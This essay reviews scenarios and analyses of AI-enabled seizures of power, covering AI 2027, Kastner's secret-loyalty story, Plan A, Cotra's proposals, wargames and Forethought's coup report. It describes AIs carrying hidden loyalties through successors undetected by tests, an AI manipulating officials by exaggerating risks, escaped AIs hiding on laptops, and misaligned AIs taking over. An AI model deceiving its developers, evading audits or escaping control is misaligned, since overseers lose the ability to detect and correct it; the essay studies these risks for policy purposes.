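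The team also gives reasons why the committee might keep its power. Some powerful people have no moral objection to doing so. Others have done illegal or unethical things while gaining power, and fear that once power is shared, somebody will use a superintelligence to expose them. Seizing power would also be unusually easy, because the AI could identify plans that are very unlikely to fail and that might avoid violence or even preserve the appearance of democracy. The team thinks committee members would have foreseen this, so the main struggle would probably have taken place in 2028. By 2030 the members would know whether their hold on power was secure, even if outsiders did not.

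The team calls both outcomes plausible and gives no odds. Later, in the introduction to Kastner's scenario, it called the committee's power a "less-than-desirable component of that ending". One reason, given in the appendix, is that a larger group is more likely to include a meaningful number of people who care about outsiders. With ten or twenty rulers, everyone else's prospects depend on the character of a few people, and the team says its hopeful ending needs "virtuous people winning power struggles". In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Alexander summed up the likely result of an uncontrolled intelligence explosion as "oligarchy or extinction", and on that view the committee is the less bad of the two outcomes.

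### The company head who acts first

Alex Kastner's October 2025 scenario for the AI Futures Project begins at OpenBrain in July 2027, before the committee exists. The head of the company expects the government to panic soon and either take over the company or push him aside. He sincerely wants AI to cure diseases, and he also likes being in control. In August he has the company's AI make its successors secretly loyal to him. He hasn't decided what he will use them for, and internal oversight fails to stop him.

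He only has to decide to keep his options open, not to become a dictator. This makes him more believable than Tegmark's leader, who had the aims of Hitler or Stalin all along.

When the government sets up its Oversight Committee, he loses his special access to the AI and becomes one of several members. A few other members also consider taking more power, and Agent-4 talks them out of it by exaggerating the risks. In early 2028 the President merges the rival companies into OpenBrain, as in the slowdown ending. Their former heads dislike him and insist on testing his AI for hidden loyalties. The tests find nothing, and officials attribute the complaints to envy, which is part of the reason for them.

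By late 2028 the AI is writing speeches and giving advice for almost every ambitious person, but it works slightly better for the company head and his allies. A politician close to him wins the presidency and makes him a special adviser. He could probably stage a coup but doesn't need one. He gradually replaces the President's other advisers with people loyal to him. Kastner compares him to a shogun, the military ruler who governed Japan while an emperor kept the title. The Chinese government negotiates with him first, and the presidents meet afterwards to shake hands on the deal.

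To an outsider, most of this period would look like the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, with a government, a committee and a prosperous country. Kastner thinks the outcome could be much worse, with a harsher police state or even genocide.

### Four assumptions and a number

Kastner lists what has to be true for the plot to work:

1. Developers solve alignment in time, so that the most advanced AIs have the goals their developers intend.
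2. Checking what goals an AI has is harder than giving it those goals, so nobody catches the plot.
3. One company and one country have a commanding lead.
4. The head of that company is hungry for power and decides to take it when he gets the chance.

Kastner admits that the first two assumptions are in tension, because if nobody can tell what goals an AI has, it is hard to see how its developers could be sure they gave it the right ones. Both could hold if good tests exist but the company doesn't run them, which Kastner allows for. The failure would then be organisational rather than scientific. He also says that believing both assumptions is fairly common, particularly at the leading AI companies, though safety researchers tend to be more pessimistic about the first.

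If alignment is so hard that governments have to coordinate a slowdown, Kastner expects officials to be watching closely inside the companies, leaving less room for a plot. He also thinks a government that took the threat seriously could stop insiders from making AIs loyal to them, and that this would be considerably easier than preventing misalignment.

The team estimates a 2% to 20% chance, assuming no AI takeover, that a company head uses AI to become dictator by any route, not just this plot. The team says the figure would be higher if it included small groups. If success needed only the four assumptions to hold, and they were independent, an even chance of each would make success about 6% likely, and a two-in-three chance of each would make it about 20% likely. In practice the assumptions aren't independent, and assuming no AI takeover already makes the first more likely.

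The team calls these figures guesses, and they vary tenfold among colleagues who share most of their assumptions. But even the lowest is far too high to ignore when the outcome might be permanent.

### A loyal AI and one that only seems loyal

Kastner's character needs unreasonable confidence that his AI is loyal, because an AI that was only using him would look the same. Kastner suggests that this might deter people from trying to take power. It would deter someone who doubted that alignment works, but by Kastner's account many people at the leading companies don't doubt it, and they are the ones with the opportunity.

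A commenter on the story thought the danger was greater than this. An AI with a secret loyalty has to pass it on to its successor without anyone noticing. Hiding that goal is no harder than hiding any other, so the company head has given his AI a reason to deceive its makers and a need to become good at it. The commenter guessed that such an AI would become misaligned in other ways too. If so, the plot tends to undermine its first assumption.

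Other comments were about the politics. One reader doubted that slightly biased media and a little sabotage could raise anyone's chance of ruling the world more than tenfold. If a company head starts with a one-in-a-thousand chance, a tenfold increase only raises it to about one in a hundred. The reader also compared the AI's position to TikTok's a few years ago, and didn't believe TikTok could have put its chosen candidate in power.

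Kastner replied that his character starts with a great deal of power and prestige, and that the AI could tailor its influence to each person. Another commenter pointed out that the AI is a collective of millions of copies, so each copy might only need to match the best human politicians. The sceptic eventually agreed that an AI with wildly superhuman political skill would probably succeed. The remaining dispute was over whether an AI would have that much skill so early, and whether it would help as much as the story requires. A further commenter noted that there is plenty of research on nudging large groups, but knew of no evidence that an AI could get particular powerful people to do particular things. Kastner's story depends on that ability more than the race ending does, because one man has to end up above everybody else.

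### The record so far

Kokotajlo had written a similar scenario before. *What 2026 Looks Like* came out in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. According to *AI 2027*, it got many things wrong but foresaw several important developments:

- chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out its steps before answering
- inference scaling, which means spending more computing power on each answer
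- sweeping American controls on exports of AI chips
- training runs that cost $100 million

In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander wrote that someone who missed the date on Kokotajlo's earlier forecast could take it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the following four years. Alexander and Kokotajlo were colleagues by then, so the verdict isn't independent, but the list of successes is still impressive. Those successes mostly concern technology and money, though, so they are little evidence of whether Kokotajlo can foresee how a committee would behave.

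*AI 2027* made predictions that readers can now check.

| Prediction | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| By mid-2025, coding agents score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs | Too fast |
| In early 2026, AI companies automate much of their coding | Largely right: AI now writes most of the leading laboratories' code |
| One American company leads, with the others 3–9 months behind | Wrong: several companies are at or near the front |
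| From mid-2026, China merges its AI research into one national effort | Not so far: Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot still release separate models |

The AI Futures Project graded its own predictions in February 2026. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* found that progress had run at about 65% of the pace in the story, and called the improvement on SWE-bench Verified surprisingly slow. The estimate is 58% to 66% when the team groups predictions by category, but counting each prediction separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. To its credit, the team thinks the lower figures are the better guide, even though the higher ones make its predictions look more accurate.

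The story's intelligence explosion starts about 21 months after publication and ends at about 33 months. At 65% of that pace, it would start at 32 months and end at 51, or late 2027 and mid-2029. The team then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, and arrived at mid-2028 to mid-2030.

One part of the grade is hard to interpret. After the team published *AI 2027*, the testing organisation METR released a study suggesting that AI tools had slowed programmers down. In a comment on the grading, the AI Futures Project (2026) said it had overestimated how much AI was helping in early 2025, and that AI was helping about as much in late 2025 as it had assumed for the start of the year. Because the forecast started from too high an estimate, the grade arguably understates progress since then.

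### The likeliest year and the middle estimate

The team's members thought 2027 was the most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI) to arrive, but many readers took it for their median, the date by which they thought AGI as likely as not to have arrived. The median is later than the most likely year when a forecast has a long tail of later dates. Suppose someone gives 2026 a 10% chance, 2027 20%, 2028 15% and 2029 12%, and spreads the remaining 43% over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but this person thinks there is a 70% chance that AGI will arrive after that, and the total doesn't pass 50% until 2029.

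Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the team began writing. By the time they published, his median was 2028, and the team's medians ranged from 2028 to 2035. They considered moving the whole story back by a year, but decided that this would take a lot of time and change none of its implications. They explained the difference in a footnote, then moved the explanation to the top of the page in November 2025. They should have expected the confusion, since they had put a year in the title and called the scenario their "best guess".

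Their later estimates have moved in both directions. In February 2026 Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. Full automation here means that a leading company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. A few months later, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028 and brought Lifland's forward by a similar amount. The project shortened its timelines slightly again in its next update.

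### The dispute over the timeline model

Alongside the story, the team published a mathematical model of when AI would become a "superhuman coder". In mid-2025 a computational physicist who writes under a pseudonym went through its equations and code and concluded that the model was pretty bad.

One of its two methods uses a METR measure called a time horizon. An AI has a time horizon of an hour if it succeeds 80% of the time at tasks that take a person an hour. The model starts with a horizon of 15 minutes, which doubles in 4.5 months. The forecasters gave roughly 40% probability each to steady doubling and to a faster curve, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

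The physicist's main objection was to the faster curve. Its doublings take 4.5 months, then 4.05, then about 3.65, and so on. Even an endless series of them adds up to only 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months. After 45 months, then, the curve reaches an infinite time horizon wherever it started. It also makes the finishing line matter much less. One forecaster thought a superhuman coder needed a horizon of 1.5 months of work, and another thought it needed ten years. With 2,000 working hours in a year, and leaving out any help from AI along the way, the curves give these waiting times:

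| Horizon needed | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% quicker |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years | 73 months | 37 months |

Making the requirement 80 times stricter adds 28 months on the steady curve and only 8 on the faster one. Another reader started the simulation with an AI that could do 15-nanosecond tasks instead of 15-minute ones. The most likely date was still mid-2026, though the median was 2035. On the faster curve with its standard settings, such an AI would take 44 months to reach 15-minute tasks and one more month to reach tasks of any length.

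The physicist granted that a curve can be useful for a while even if it later breaks down, but wanted strong evidence for choosing such an odd one. The team's arguments were thin. For example, it had cited companies releasing models sooner after training as evidence of faster growth. The physicist showed that this was, if anything, evidence against it, and Lifland agreed to remove the argument. The original model also included no uncertainty about the 10%, although few numbers affected the result more.

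Lifland checked the critique for errors before it appeared. He accepted some of it and revised the model, which now allows for uncertainty about the 10%. He still disagreed about method, and the physicist thought most of the objections still applied to the revised model. The team also pointed out that its preferred method, which relies on benchmark scores and the gaps between benchmarks and real work, makes much less use of the faster curve.

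Kokotajlo also replied that the team had first set the date from his own median, which rested on general arguments and a crude early version of the calculation. He said they used the published model mostly to check that 2027 was plausible, and would have rewritten the story if it had produced a very different result. A team member estimated that they had put about 5% as much effort into the model as into the scenario, and thought almost none of the scenario's reviewers had looked at the model.

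That reply largely protects the story, because flaws in the equation don't undermine a plot the team didn't derive from it. But it also means the equation gave the date less support than readers supposed. The website describes *AI 2027* as "research-backed", and the backing for the date was mainly the judgement of a few experienced forecasters.

### Wrong dates and wrong mechanisms

If *AI 2027* is wrong only in placing everything two years too early, its account of the committee hardly changes. There would be a different president and perhaps better oversight, but the same people would face the same temptations. Kastner similarly says that his own story, which borrows its dates and speeds from *AI 2027*, should work with others.

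An error about mechanism is more serious, because it can remove a step that the outcome requires. The shortfall in AI's help with research in 2025 could be either kind of error. If each new model speeds up research a little more, the intelligence explosion is only delayed. If the speedup levels off because experiments take too long or cost too much, the explosion may never happen, and without it nobody gets the large numbers of superhuman researchers that both scenarios depend on.

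Assuming a single leading company looks like a clear error of mechanism. The AI Futures Project noticed it early. In January, its *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) observed that a few companies seemed to be competing for first place, and it told a new story in which OpenBrain has two rivals only one month behind. Such a short lead doesn't rule out a takeover by the committee, since the President could still merge the companies. The short lead is a bigger problem for Kastner's scenario, in which a company head takes power. His rivals would have AIs nearly as good as his when they asked to test it, and he could count on the tests finding nothing only if the government removed those rivals first.

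## The case for testing plans by writing out a whole future

A scenario with the wrong dates, or the wrong number of leading companies, can still show that a plan won't work. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* gives this as a reason for writing scenarios alongside policy papers. It claims that many proposals for handling advanced AI fail as soon as someone tries to write a plausible future in which they help.

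It compares this exercise to war planning. A general who proposes an invasion has to say which army lands on which beach, which harbour the reinforcements will use and where the counterattack will probably come from. Nobody would accept "land everyone here and drive to the capital" as a plan. Most proposals for AI have about that little detail, and the team wants the proposals' supporters to spell them out as a general would.

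### How to run the test

The team calls this scenario scrutiny. In practice it comes to five steps:

1. State the policy concretely enough that somebody could carry it out.
2. Start from a plausible situation and write down what happens next, then what happens after that.
3. At each point, ask whether the world is "in equilibrium", meaning that every actor has already done whatever best serves its interests, given what the others are doing. If somebody is passing up an obvious advantage, write down why.
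4. Change an assumption. What if alignment is much harder than expected? What if the head of the company secretly wants to be a dictator?
5. Revise the policy or the story, and go through it again.

Most of the value comes from the question about equilibrium. A writer controls all the characters, so they can easily let a rival government do nothing for a year to make the plot work.

A reader of the proposal objected that governments don't behave like this, citing Donald Trump's tariffs and export controls as policies that follow no national interest. The reader thought a televised insult from Xi Jinping could change American policy more than any shift in incentives. The team had partly allowed for this by letting people in a story act out of ignorance or fail to coordinate, as long as the writer states this in the story. When the subject is seizing power, it also helps to consider the interests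 of individuals instead of countries, since a president can gain from something that harms the United States.

### What the test is supposed to catch

Writing out a whole future can show that a proposal is too vague or rests on a bad analogy. Many people favour "democratic, multinational development" of AGI, but anyone writing a scenario has to specify who votes, and on what. The case for retraining workers replaced by AI is that people who lost their jobs to earlier machines found new ones. That analogy fails if AI does all the office work and people move into manual jobs, because the automated researchers can then start on robotics, and the retrained workers lose their jobs again.

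A proposal can also leave out what happens after its goal is met. Many American strategies amount to reaching AGI before China, and the team quotes the writer Gwern asking "Then what?" If China were a year behind, the United States could spend that year sabotaging Chinese projects, selling China access, or enjoying fast growth until the Chinese systems arrive. A strategy that doesn't specify who would choose among these options omits what matters most to anyone worried about a coup.

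The team found one of its own mistakes this way. In its next scenario, it wanted the United States and China to agree to pause AI development before AI could outperform the best human programmers. When the writers reached the pause, they saw that each country would need to check what the other was doing, and that much of the technology for checking didn't exist. So they went back and added a crash programme to build it. They also changed their priorities in the real world, and now want work on verification to start early.

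Daniel Kokotajlo has since qualified this a little. He said in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that inspectors could enforce a pause today by visiting the data centres and feeling whether the chips were cold. But nobody could then use the chips, perhaps for six to eighteen months, while engineers built something better. Writing out the scenario therefore revealed a large loss that early spending could avoid. That is useful to know, though it is a weaker finding than that the plan is impossible.

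The team uses liability law as an example of a policy that doesn't address the main problem. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has to choose between running an AI that may be misaligned and losing its lead to China. A law that makes AI companies pay for the harm they cause may have prevented some reckless product launches earlier, but it barely affects this decision. It would do even less to prevent a coup, because a plotter who succeeds can control the courts and one who fails faces worse penalties than damages.

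A supporter of liability law can reply that the story is implausible and that criminals misusing AI are a more likely danger. The team accepts this as a fair answer. A failed test shows that the policy wouldn't work in the story, but people can still argue about whether to reject the policy or the story. The team criticizes people who expect a race and misaligned AI but still recommend liability law.

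### Plan A and the concentration of power

In *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, the AI Futures Project tests its own policies by writing out a whole future. It no longer expects the winner of a race to have much of a lead. But it still thinks a tiny group, or one person, could control the world's only superintelligences for some months, with options that would in effect include taking over the world.

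The plan's main protection is a ban on intelligence explosions. Under the ban, a company six months ahead has a slightly better product but nothing that would let it overpower a government. From 2029, companies must also publish how they train their AIs and what happens in their research data centres, although customers' conversations stay private and the finished models aren't free to copy. Dozens of companies around the world use the published methods to catch up.

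Publication is also meant to expose secret loyalties. Kokotajlo compares it to the list of ingredients on food, because outsiders can look at the training and judge for themselves whether an AI is as honest as the company says. They could also check whether a president had AIs trained to obey him personally in a constitutional crisis. Some of Kokotajlo's co-authors thought ordinary auditing would probably be enough. He disagreed because auditors see only part of the picture, can't discuss it with outsiders, and may be open to pressure from the companies or the government.

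If the deal breaks down, each side can destroy the computing power the other has added since signing it. The United States builds its new data centres in places like Mongolia and China builds some in Canada, so that neither has to bomb the other's territory. Without this option, a country that cheated after several years would start its intelligence explosion with perhaps ten or a hundred times the computing power it had at the outset.

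Other measures come later. A citizens' dividend gives people an income when only 8% of Americans still have jobs, honest AI advisers help voters see through propaganda, and governments may agree not to train AIs for persuasion. In the mid-2030s somebody invents reliable lie detectors, and voters make politicians use them. Kokotajlo admits that rulers could easily have used them to find potential whistleblowers instead.

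When the interviewer asked whether all this would stop a president who wanted to be a dictator, Kokotajlo said he didn't think it was enough. He claims only that power would be less concentrated than under the other plans his team compared that continue to build superhuman AI, not that it would be less concentrated than it is now. He allows that shutting AI down altogether might be even better.

### Which parts are predictions

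The team recommends the deal but doesn't expect it to happen. It intends what comes after the deal as a prediction of what would happen if the deal were made. Some details fall between recommendation and prediction. For example, the dividend pays foreigners less than Americans, which the team thinks is wrong but realistic. Many readers couldn't tell the recommendations from the predictions, and Kokotajlo said he felt "a bit bad about this".

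A deeper problem is that the scenario treats America differently from its rivals. As Astral Codex Ten explains, the United States makes only good choices by assumption, while its rivals follow their incentives and try to cheat when they would benefit. This is reasonable for a document that advises America, but it leaves untested whether the American president and the heads of the American companies, who are best placed to seize power, would have an incentive to depart from the plan.

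Elsewhere, Kokotajlo says that a company head or president might be tempted to race ahead and become a global dictator, but that neither could be sure of winning the struggle that would follow, and frightened rivals might start a war or send an assassin. Almost everyone else has good reason to want the deal. This is a decent argument that a coalition for the deal could form, but it doesn't show what a president would do after signing, when he would control inspectors and regulators and have extensive emergency authority.

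A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement found another gap of the same kind. If AI dominates the 2028 election and voters dislike the AI companies, a candidate could go further than any rival by promising a government takeover of the companies, which the law might well allow. *AI 2027* had a president merge the companies, but the reader couldn't find a government takeover among the possibilities in its successor.

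### Too many things have to go right

*Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, by the blogger thezvi, collects dozens of responses to Plan A. The AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn's first reaction was that "too many low probability things have to go right", but he then said he had mistaken a hard problem for a bad plan. Thezvi answered that unlikely things happen all the time, so a scenario without any unlikely events would be even less likely.

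That answer works for details the plan doesn't depend on, such as the data centres being in Mongolia. A story can include a thousand of these, and it doesn't matter that they won't all come true. But the answer doesn't work for things the plan requires. If a plan needs six independent things to happen, each with an 80% chance, it succeeds about 26% of the time, no matter how many other surprising things happen.

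The authors put the chance that Plan A, or something like it, is adopted at 5% to 20%, and Kokotajlo mentions roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if governments adopt it. Together these give a 4% to 17% chance that it is adopted and avoids catastrophe. That would be poor for a forecast, but Plan A is a recommendation, so it matters more what happens to people who aim for it and achieve only part of it. Ryan Greenblatt, a co-author, thinks partial versions would still be good, because verification and strong transparency provide most of the benefit.

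Some of the partial versions look worse. In the discussion of the essay *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, a commenter argued that every plan for surviving AI without concentrating power has a variant that is identical except that it gives power to the people carrying it out, and that they would always prefer the variant. For instance, Washington and Beijing might keep everything in Plan A except the protections that stop companies from storing people's conversations with AI, because both governments would like to read those conversations. Kokotajlo replied that there are degrees of concentration, and that several governments sharing power, some of them real democracies, would be far less bad than a single dictator. He is right, but the commenter's argument still applies to any power that the governments can share among themselves at the public's expense.

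The essay criticizes the deal for having no procedure for settling disputes. A training method is forbidden if most nations think it unsafe, "weighted by bargaining clout". Each side can also wreck the other's economy. If America came to depend on AI more than China did, China might gain by destroying everyone's computing power for reasons unrelated to safety. Kokotajlo said the team had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better idea.

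These critics are doing what the method is meant to encourage. They could find the flaws because the plan specified where the data centres would be and who could destroy them. Because of feedback, Kokotajlo also now wishes the scenario had opened with America regulating its own companies before approaching China.

### A worked example: selling the internal model

Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI forecasting and risk, made two much smaller proposals a month before Plan A appeared. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, starts from the worry that a lead of a few months could become decisive in an intelligence explosion. The police and armed forces might then depend entirely on one company's AI, or the company might keep its best AI to itself and develop weapons with it. She suggests two rules:

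- Companies must offer for sale any model they use internally.
- Companies must train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls that make it hard for the chief executive or anyone else to train them secretly to do something different.

Suppose Congress passes only the sales rule. A leading company has just finished a model that greatly speeds up its research, and it wants to keep the model from its rivals. It charges a million dollars an hour, or sets aside so few computers for customers that the waiting list is a year long. The company has obeyed the law, but its rivals still have no practical access to the model. So the rule needs to cover price and quantity as well. One of Plan A's early policies would help by requiring companies to devote, say, 80% of their computing power to customers and only 20% to research.

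Now the model really is on sale. It is very good at finding flaws in software, and anyone can buy it, including criminals and foreign intelligence services. Officials ask for an exemption for dangerous models. The company gladly agrees, because its best model will always count as dangerous and so will always be exempt. Congress could close this loophole by banning the internal use of any exempted model, or by allowing sales only to approved customers. Under the second option, whoever approves the customers decides who gets the most powerful AI in the world, and a president would want that power.

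The company head in Kastner's story, who makes his AIs secretly loyal to him, would have no objection to the sales rule. He gains power because nearly every ambitious person takes advice from his AI, so a law requiring him to sell it to them would help him. The sales rule protects people from an AI that a company keeps to itself, but it is useless or harmful against secret loyalty unless the obedience rule is also in force and somebody can check compliance with it.

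The rule that AIs must obey the law would be a good defence against a company head, but a much weaker one against a head of government who can change the law or decide what it means, such as a president with a compliant legislature. One of Cotra's readers pointed out that the executive branch might take partial or full control of the companies.

Cotra says that both rules need a third party to verify compliance, and the exercise suggests how demanding that job is. If the dangerous period lasts only months, an annual audit would miss it. The verifier would have to be inside the company, able to see training as it happens and free to report to more than one branch of government. The test adds these requirements to her proposals but doesn't show that the proposals are bad, and the two rules clearly work better together than separately.

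### Letting opponents write the plot

Someone working through an example like this alone has to imagine what the company, the officials and the plotter would each do, and will probably miss some of their better ideas. In a wargame, other people play those parts and try to win. The AI Futures Project runs its tabletop exercise partly because players who pursue their own goals tend to produce a story that is roughly in equilibrium.

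The team has run about 100 games. Most begin a few months before AI can automate AI research, and players do whatever they think their government, company or AI would really do. A game covers about a year in six or seven turns. Kokotajlo says the usual result resembles *AI 2027*, including the power struggle between the President and the companies. Other countries are slow to recognize what is happening, and the public is furious but achieves little. If the person playing the AI decides that it is misaligned, the AI can usually take over by the end. If it is aligned, the players still face the problem of concentrated power.

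In three or four games, the players ended up in the same situation, which nobody had planned. Countries had shut down most data centres after an AI escaped, a secret government project was continuing with smuggled chips, and the escaped AI was hiding on laptops. Several groups reaching this outcome separately is better evidence that the incentives lead there than a single author imagining it.

About ten games have started from Plan A, and these have gone much better on average. In roughly two of the failures, the countries limited computing power without requiring transparency and made little progress on alignment, and then a new administration lifted the limits. Kokotajlo also recalls a game in which alignment succeeded, but the American president became dictator and divided the world with Xi while Europe tried to stop them. The better average is only weak evidence for the plan as a whole,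 because these games begin with both countries already wanting a deal, which many critics consider the least likely step.

Another game, Intelligence Rising, is more thoroughly documented. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) reports on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, usually with 8 to 12 players. Two teams play states and two play technology companies. Each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions and divides its research effort among branches of a "technology tree", and it can keep either choice secret. A facilitator then decides the outcome of all the teams' moves together. A team that builds the most advanced AI rolls dice to find out whether that AI is safe.

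Several results bear on stories about taking power:

- More than one team often reached the most advanced AI on the last turn, so there was no single winner.
- Teams that were behind quite often attacked the leader to stop it from finishing.
- Few games produced an agreement to slow down or develop AI jointly, and usually at least one party to it cheated.
- American companies frequently acted behind their government's back, and often kept the final decision on releasing the AI even after forming a partnership with it.
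- The American government very rarely used the Defense Production Act, the law with which the President merges the companies in *AI 2027*.
- No team ever delayed releasing its most advanced AI because of safety concerns, though the facilitator offered that choice in almost every game.

The last result is striking because so many of the players knew about AI risk, though players have little reason to wait in a game that ends the same afternoon. The rules partly explain other results. The designers had companies race ahead unless governments acted early, so it is unsurprising that governments were usually late. They also made an American takeover of a company pass extra checks, to represent opposition from Congress or the courts.

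Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge further problems. The three facilitators whose recollections they analyse helped design the game and write the paper, and only 17 of the 43 games have a written record on the standard form. Most players were British, American or European, and many were less comfortable playing China. The game also has a gap when it comes to AI-enabled coups, because each company is one team. A company can hide its moves from other teams, but the rules give no special role to an executive who deceives his own staff.

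RAND, an American research institute, uses a different design. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, in which players act as the President's top security officials in a mock meeting and recommend a response. Girven counted 52 two-hour games across nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 players a game, and RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the number of games in the hundreds. The games are meant to prepare officials for a crisis. Because all the players advise the same president, the format is not well suited to exploring what happens if the president is the one trying to take power.

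The post *It is time to start war gaming for AGI* describes five exercises that explored that question without AI. Barton Gellman of the Brennan Center for Justice organised them, and they began with an authoritarian candidate winning the American presidency. The 175 participants came from both parties and included veterans of the first Trump administration. Adding a loyal AI workforce to an exercise like that would test Kastner's story better than any of the games above.

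Wargames suit coups better than AI takeovers in one respect, because people can play a president or a company head much more convincingly than a superintelligence. Steven Adler, who played the AI in the AI Futures exercise, noted in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* that a real superintelligence would have better plans than his. The same problem affects coup wargames to some extent, because the leaders would have superhuman advisers.

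### Several futures instead of one

Wargames and scenario scrutiny both follow one course of events at a time. Scenario planning, which is older than the application of either method to AI, starts with several futures and looks for a plan that would hold up in all of them. Herman Kahn pioneered it at RAND in the 1960s, and the oil company Shell made it famous in business by coping with the 1973 oil crisis much better than its competitors. The Centre for Future Generations applies it to AI with five scenarios and recommends testing policies against all of them.

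The AI Futures Project says that scenario planning explores possibilities, whereas scenario scrutiny strengthens one plan. Cotra's sales rule illustrates the difference. If AI improves slowly and several companies stay level with each other, the rule burdens them little and changes little, because they already sell nearly everything they have. If one company pulls ahead, the rule could matter enormously. If the government takes over the companies, the rule may not apply to the government as their owner. A planner who compared these futures would conclude that the rule is a light safeguard against one of them and would look for another way to guard against government control. Someone who had written only the story in which one company pulls ahead might never notice that the rule may fail under government control.

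*AI 2040* compares Plan A with four alternatives: fighting China's AI projects, using up America's lead to work on safety, racing, and shutting AI down. All five are choices in much the same world, where superintelligence is close. People who think it is decades away have no reason to accept the burdens of Plan A, as the blogger who collected the objections agrees. A planner in Shell's tradition would want to know what downsides the policies would have if those people are right.

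### What the method costs, and what a pass is worth

The team names several drawbacks of its own method. A scenario doesn't show how sure its writers are of each part, since a sentence like "Then, with 38% probability, the United States nationalizes AGI" would be awkward in a story. Readers may argue about details that don't matter. A busy official can take in a list of principles much faster than a novella. Writers may also become more confident because they have been concrete, while remaining confused about whatever they skipped. The team considers the biggest risk to be anchoring on a single story, since even the best guess about the future is probably wrong, and it advises choosing policies that would work in many other worlds. This advice comes close to conceding that scenario scrutiny should be used alongside scenario planning.

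The team therefore considers passing the test necessary but not sufficient. Similarly, a client can reasonably refuse to consider a builder who hasn't submitted a blueprint, a budget and structural calculations, but submitting them isn't enough to earn the contract. The team thinks even a one-page scenario is better than none.

Writing out a full scenario is plainly not sufficient to test a plan, but the claim that it is necessary is harder to defend for modest policies. The team suggests that supporters of a small measure imagine a future in which it makes the difference, then ask how contrived the story had to be. A measure that helps slightly in each of a hundred unusual situations would do badly on this test, because each story would look contrived. Many ordinary checks on power are like this, including independent courts and a free press. The demand for a full scenario is fairer to a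 plan like Plan A, which asks two rival governments to make their economies vulnerable to each other.

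## The case for analysing routes and giving them probabilities

Independent courts and a free press look more valuable in an analysis that lists the routes to power and considers what blocks each one. People who prefer this kind of analysis think the argument should be based on a threat model, with stories used only to illustrate it.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from the research institute Forethought, is the fullest example. Tom Davidson, one of the report's three authors, works at Forethought. The report starts with what advanced AI could do, then describes three things that would make a coup easier, and then covers particular routes and safeguards. It also has several short stories in boxes, but a reader could skip them all and still follow the argument, so a critic who finds one of them far-fetched hasn't yet refuted it.

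The analysis also needs fewer assumptions than a story does. Kastner's plot works only if developers solve alignment and one company has a commanding lead. Davidson and his co-authors think a single leading project would make a coup significantly more likely, but they consider the risk serious even with several equally capable companies. They also don't assume that alignment succeeds. Somebody could stage a coup with AIs that only seemed loyal, and rule until the AIs took over themselves.

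The scenarios assume AI that beats the best human experts at whatever a plotter needs, such as designing weapons and hacking, and that can control robots good enough to replace soldiers. That is a strong assumption, and most of the report depends on it.

### Why coups have needed so many people

In AXRP's episode 46, Davidson explains military coups with a theory from *Seizing Power*, a book by the political scientist Naunihal Singh. Soldiers don't want to fight each other, so each mostly wants to be on the winning side. An officer who hates the government still obeys it, because he expects other officers to arrest him if he rebels. They would arrest him for much the same reason, even if they hate the government too.

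Plotters have to replace this expectation with the belief that the coup has already succeeded, which is why they capture radio stations. Their announcement has to be plausible. Nobody would believe that the whole country has always supported the plotters, but listeners may believe that the senior generals do. The claim becomes more credible when the plotters occupy important buildings, and with every hour that nobody contradicts it. Plotters also commonly call the top commanders to a meeting, tell them that everyone there has agreed to a coup, and see whether anyone objects.

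An officer's own opinion may have little effect on whether he joins a coup. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that he gains 10 points if he ends up on the winning side, loses 10 if he ends up on the losing side, and gains 2 extra points for supporting the elected government because he prefers it. If he thinks the coup has a chance *p* of succeeding, he expects 20*p* − 10 points from joining it and 12 − 20*p* from opposing it, so he joins if *p* is above 55%. An entire army of officers like him, all of whom prefer the government, would join the plotters if the radio convinced them that the coup's chance of success was above that threshold.

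So a minority can win, as in Davidson's example of a plotter with a tenth of the army who storms the right buildings and frightens the key commanders into silence. Most of the other soldiers may prefer the old government, but they can't safely tell each other so. He agrees that if two thirds of an army knew they all supported the government, the remaining third would lose.

The army's support isn't always enough to stay in power. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that became so unpopular throughout society that it gave way to a more democratic one. The officers had the guns, but the country couldn't function well without everyone else's cooperation.

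Elected leaders can also seize power from the inside, in what scholars call an executive coup or self-coup. They fill the courts and the legislature with loyalists and change the law until nothing constrains them. Davidson's main example is Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy for decades in the twentieth century but had become authoritarian by 2020. The struggle went back and forth, and at one point opponents jailed the head of state. A leader attempting this needs a broad coalition and has to offer its members a justification they can accept.

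AI soldiers' behaviour wouldn't have to depend on who was winning. Davidson thinks a plotter might succeed if 10% of a country's military AIs were secretly loyal to him and the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. In this example, telling military AIs to stand aside when they are unsure who is in charge could help the plotter win, even if the instruction was meant as a precaution. But an AI that reliably resisted an illegal seizure of power, whatever the other AIs seemed to be doing, would be harder to win over than Singh's officers, because no broadcast would change its behaviour. Whether automating an army makes coups easier or harder therefore depends on the AIs' instructions and on who can change them.

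### Doing without the people

Forethought identifies three ways in which AI could free a plotter from depending on others:

- **Loyal workforces:** AIs that openly obey one leader replace soldiers, officials or engineers.
- **Secret loyalties:** AIs appear to serve an institution but really serve somebody else.
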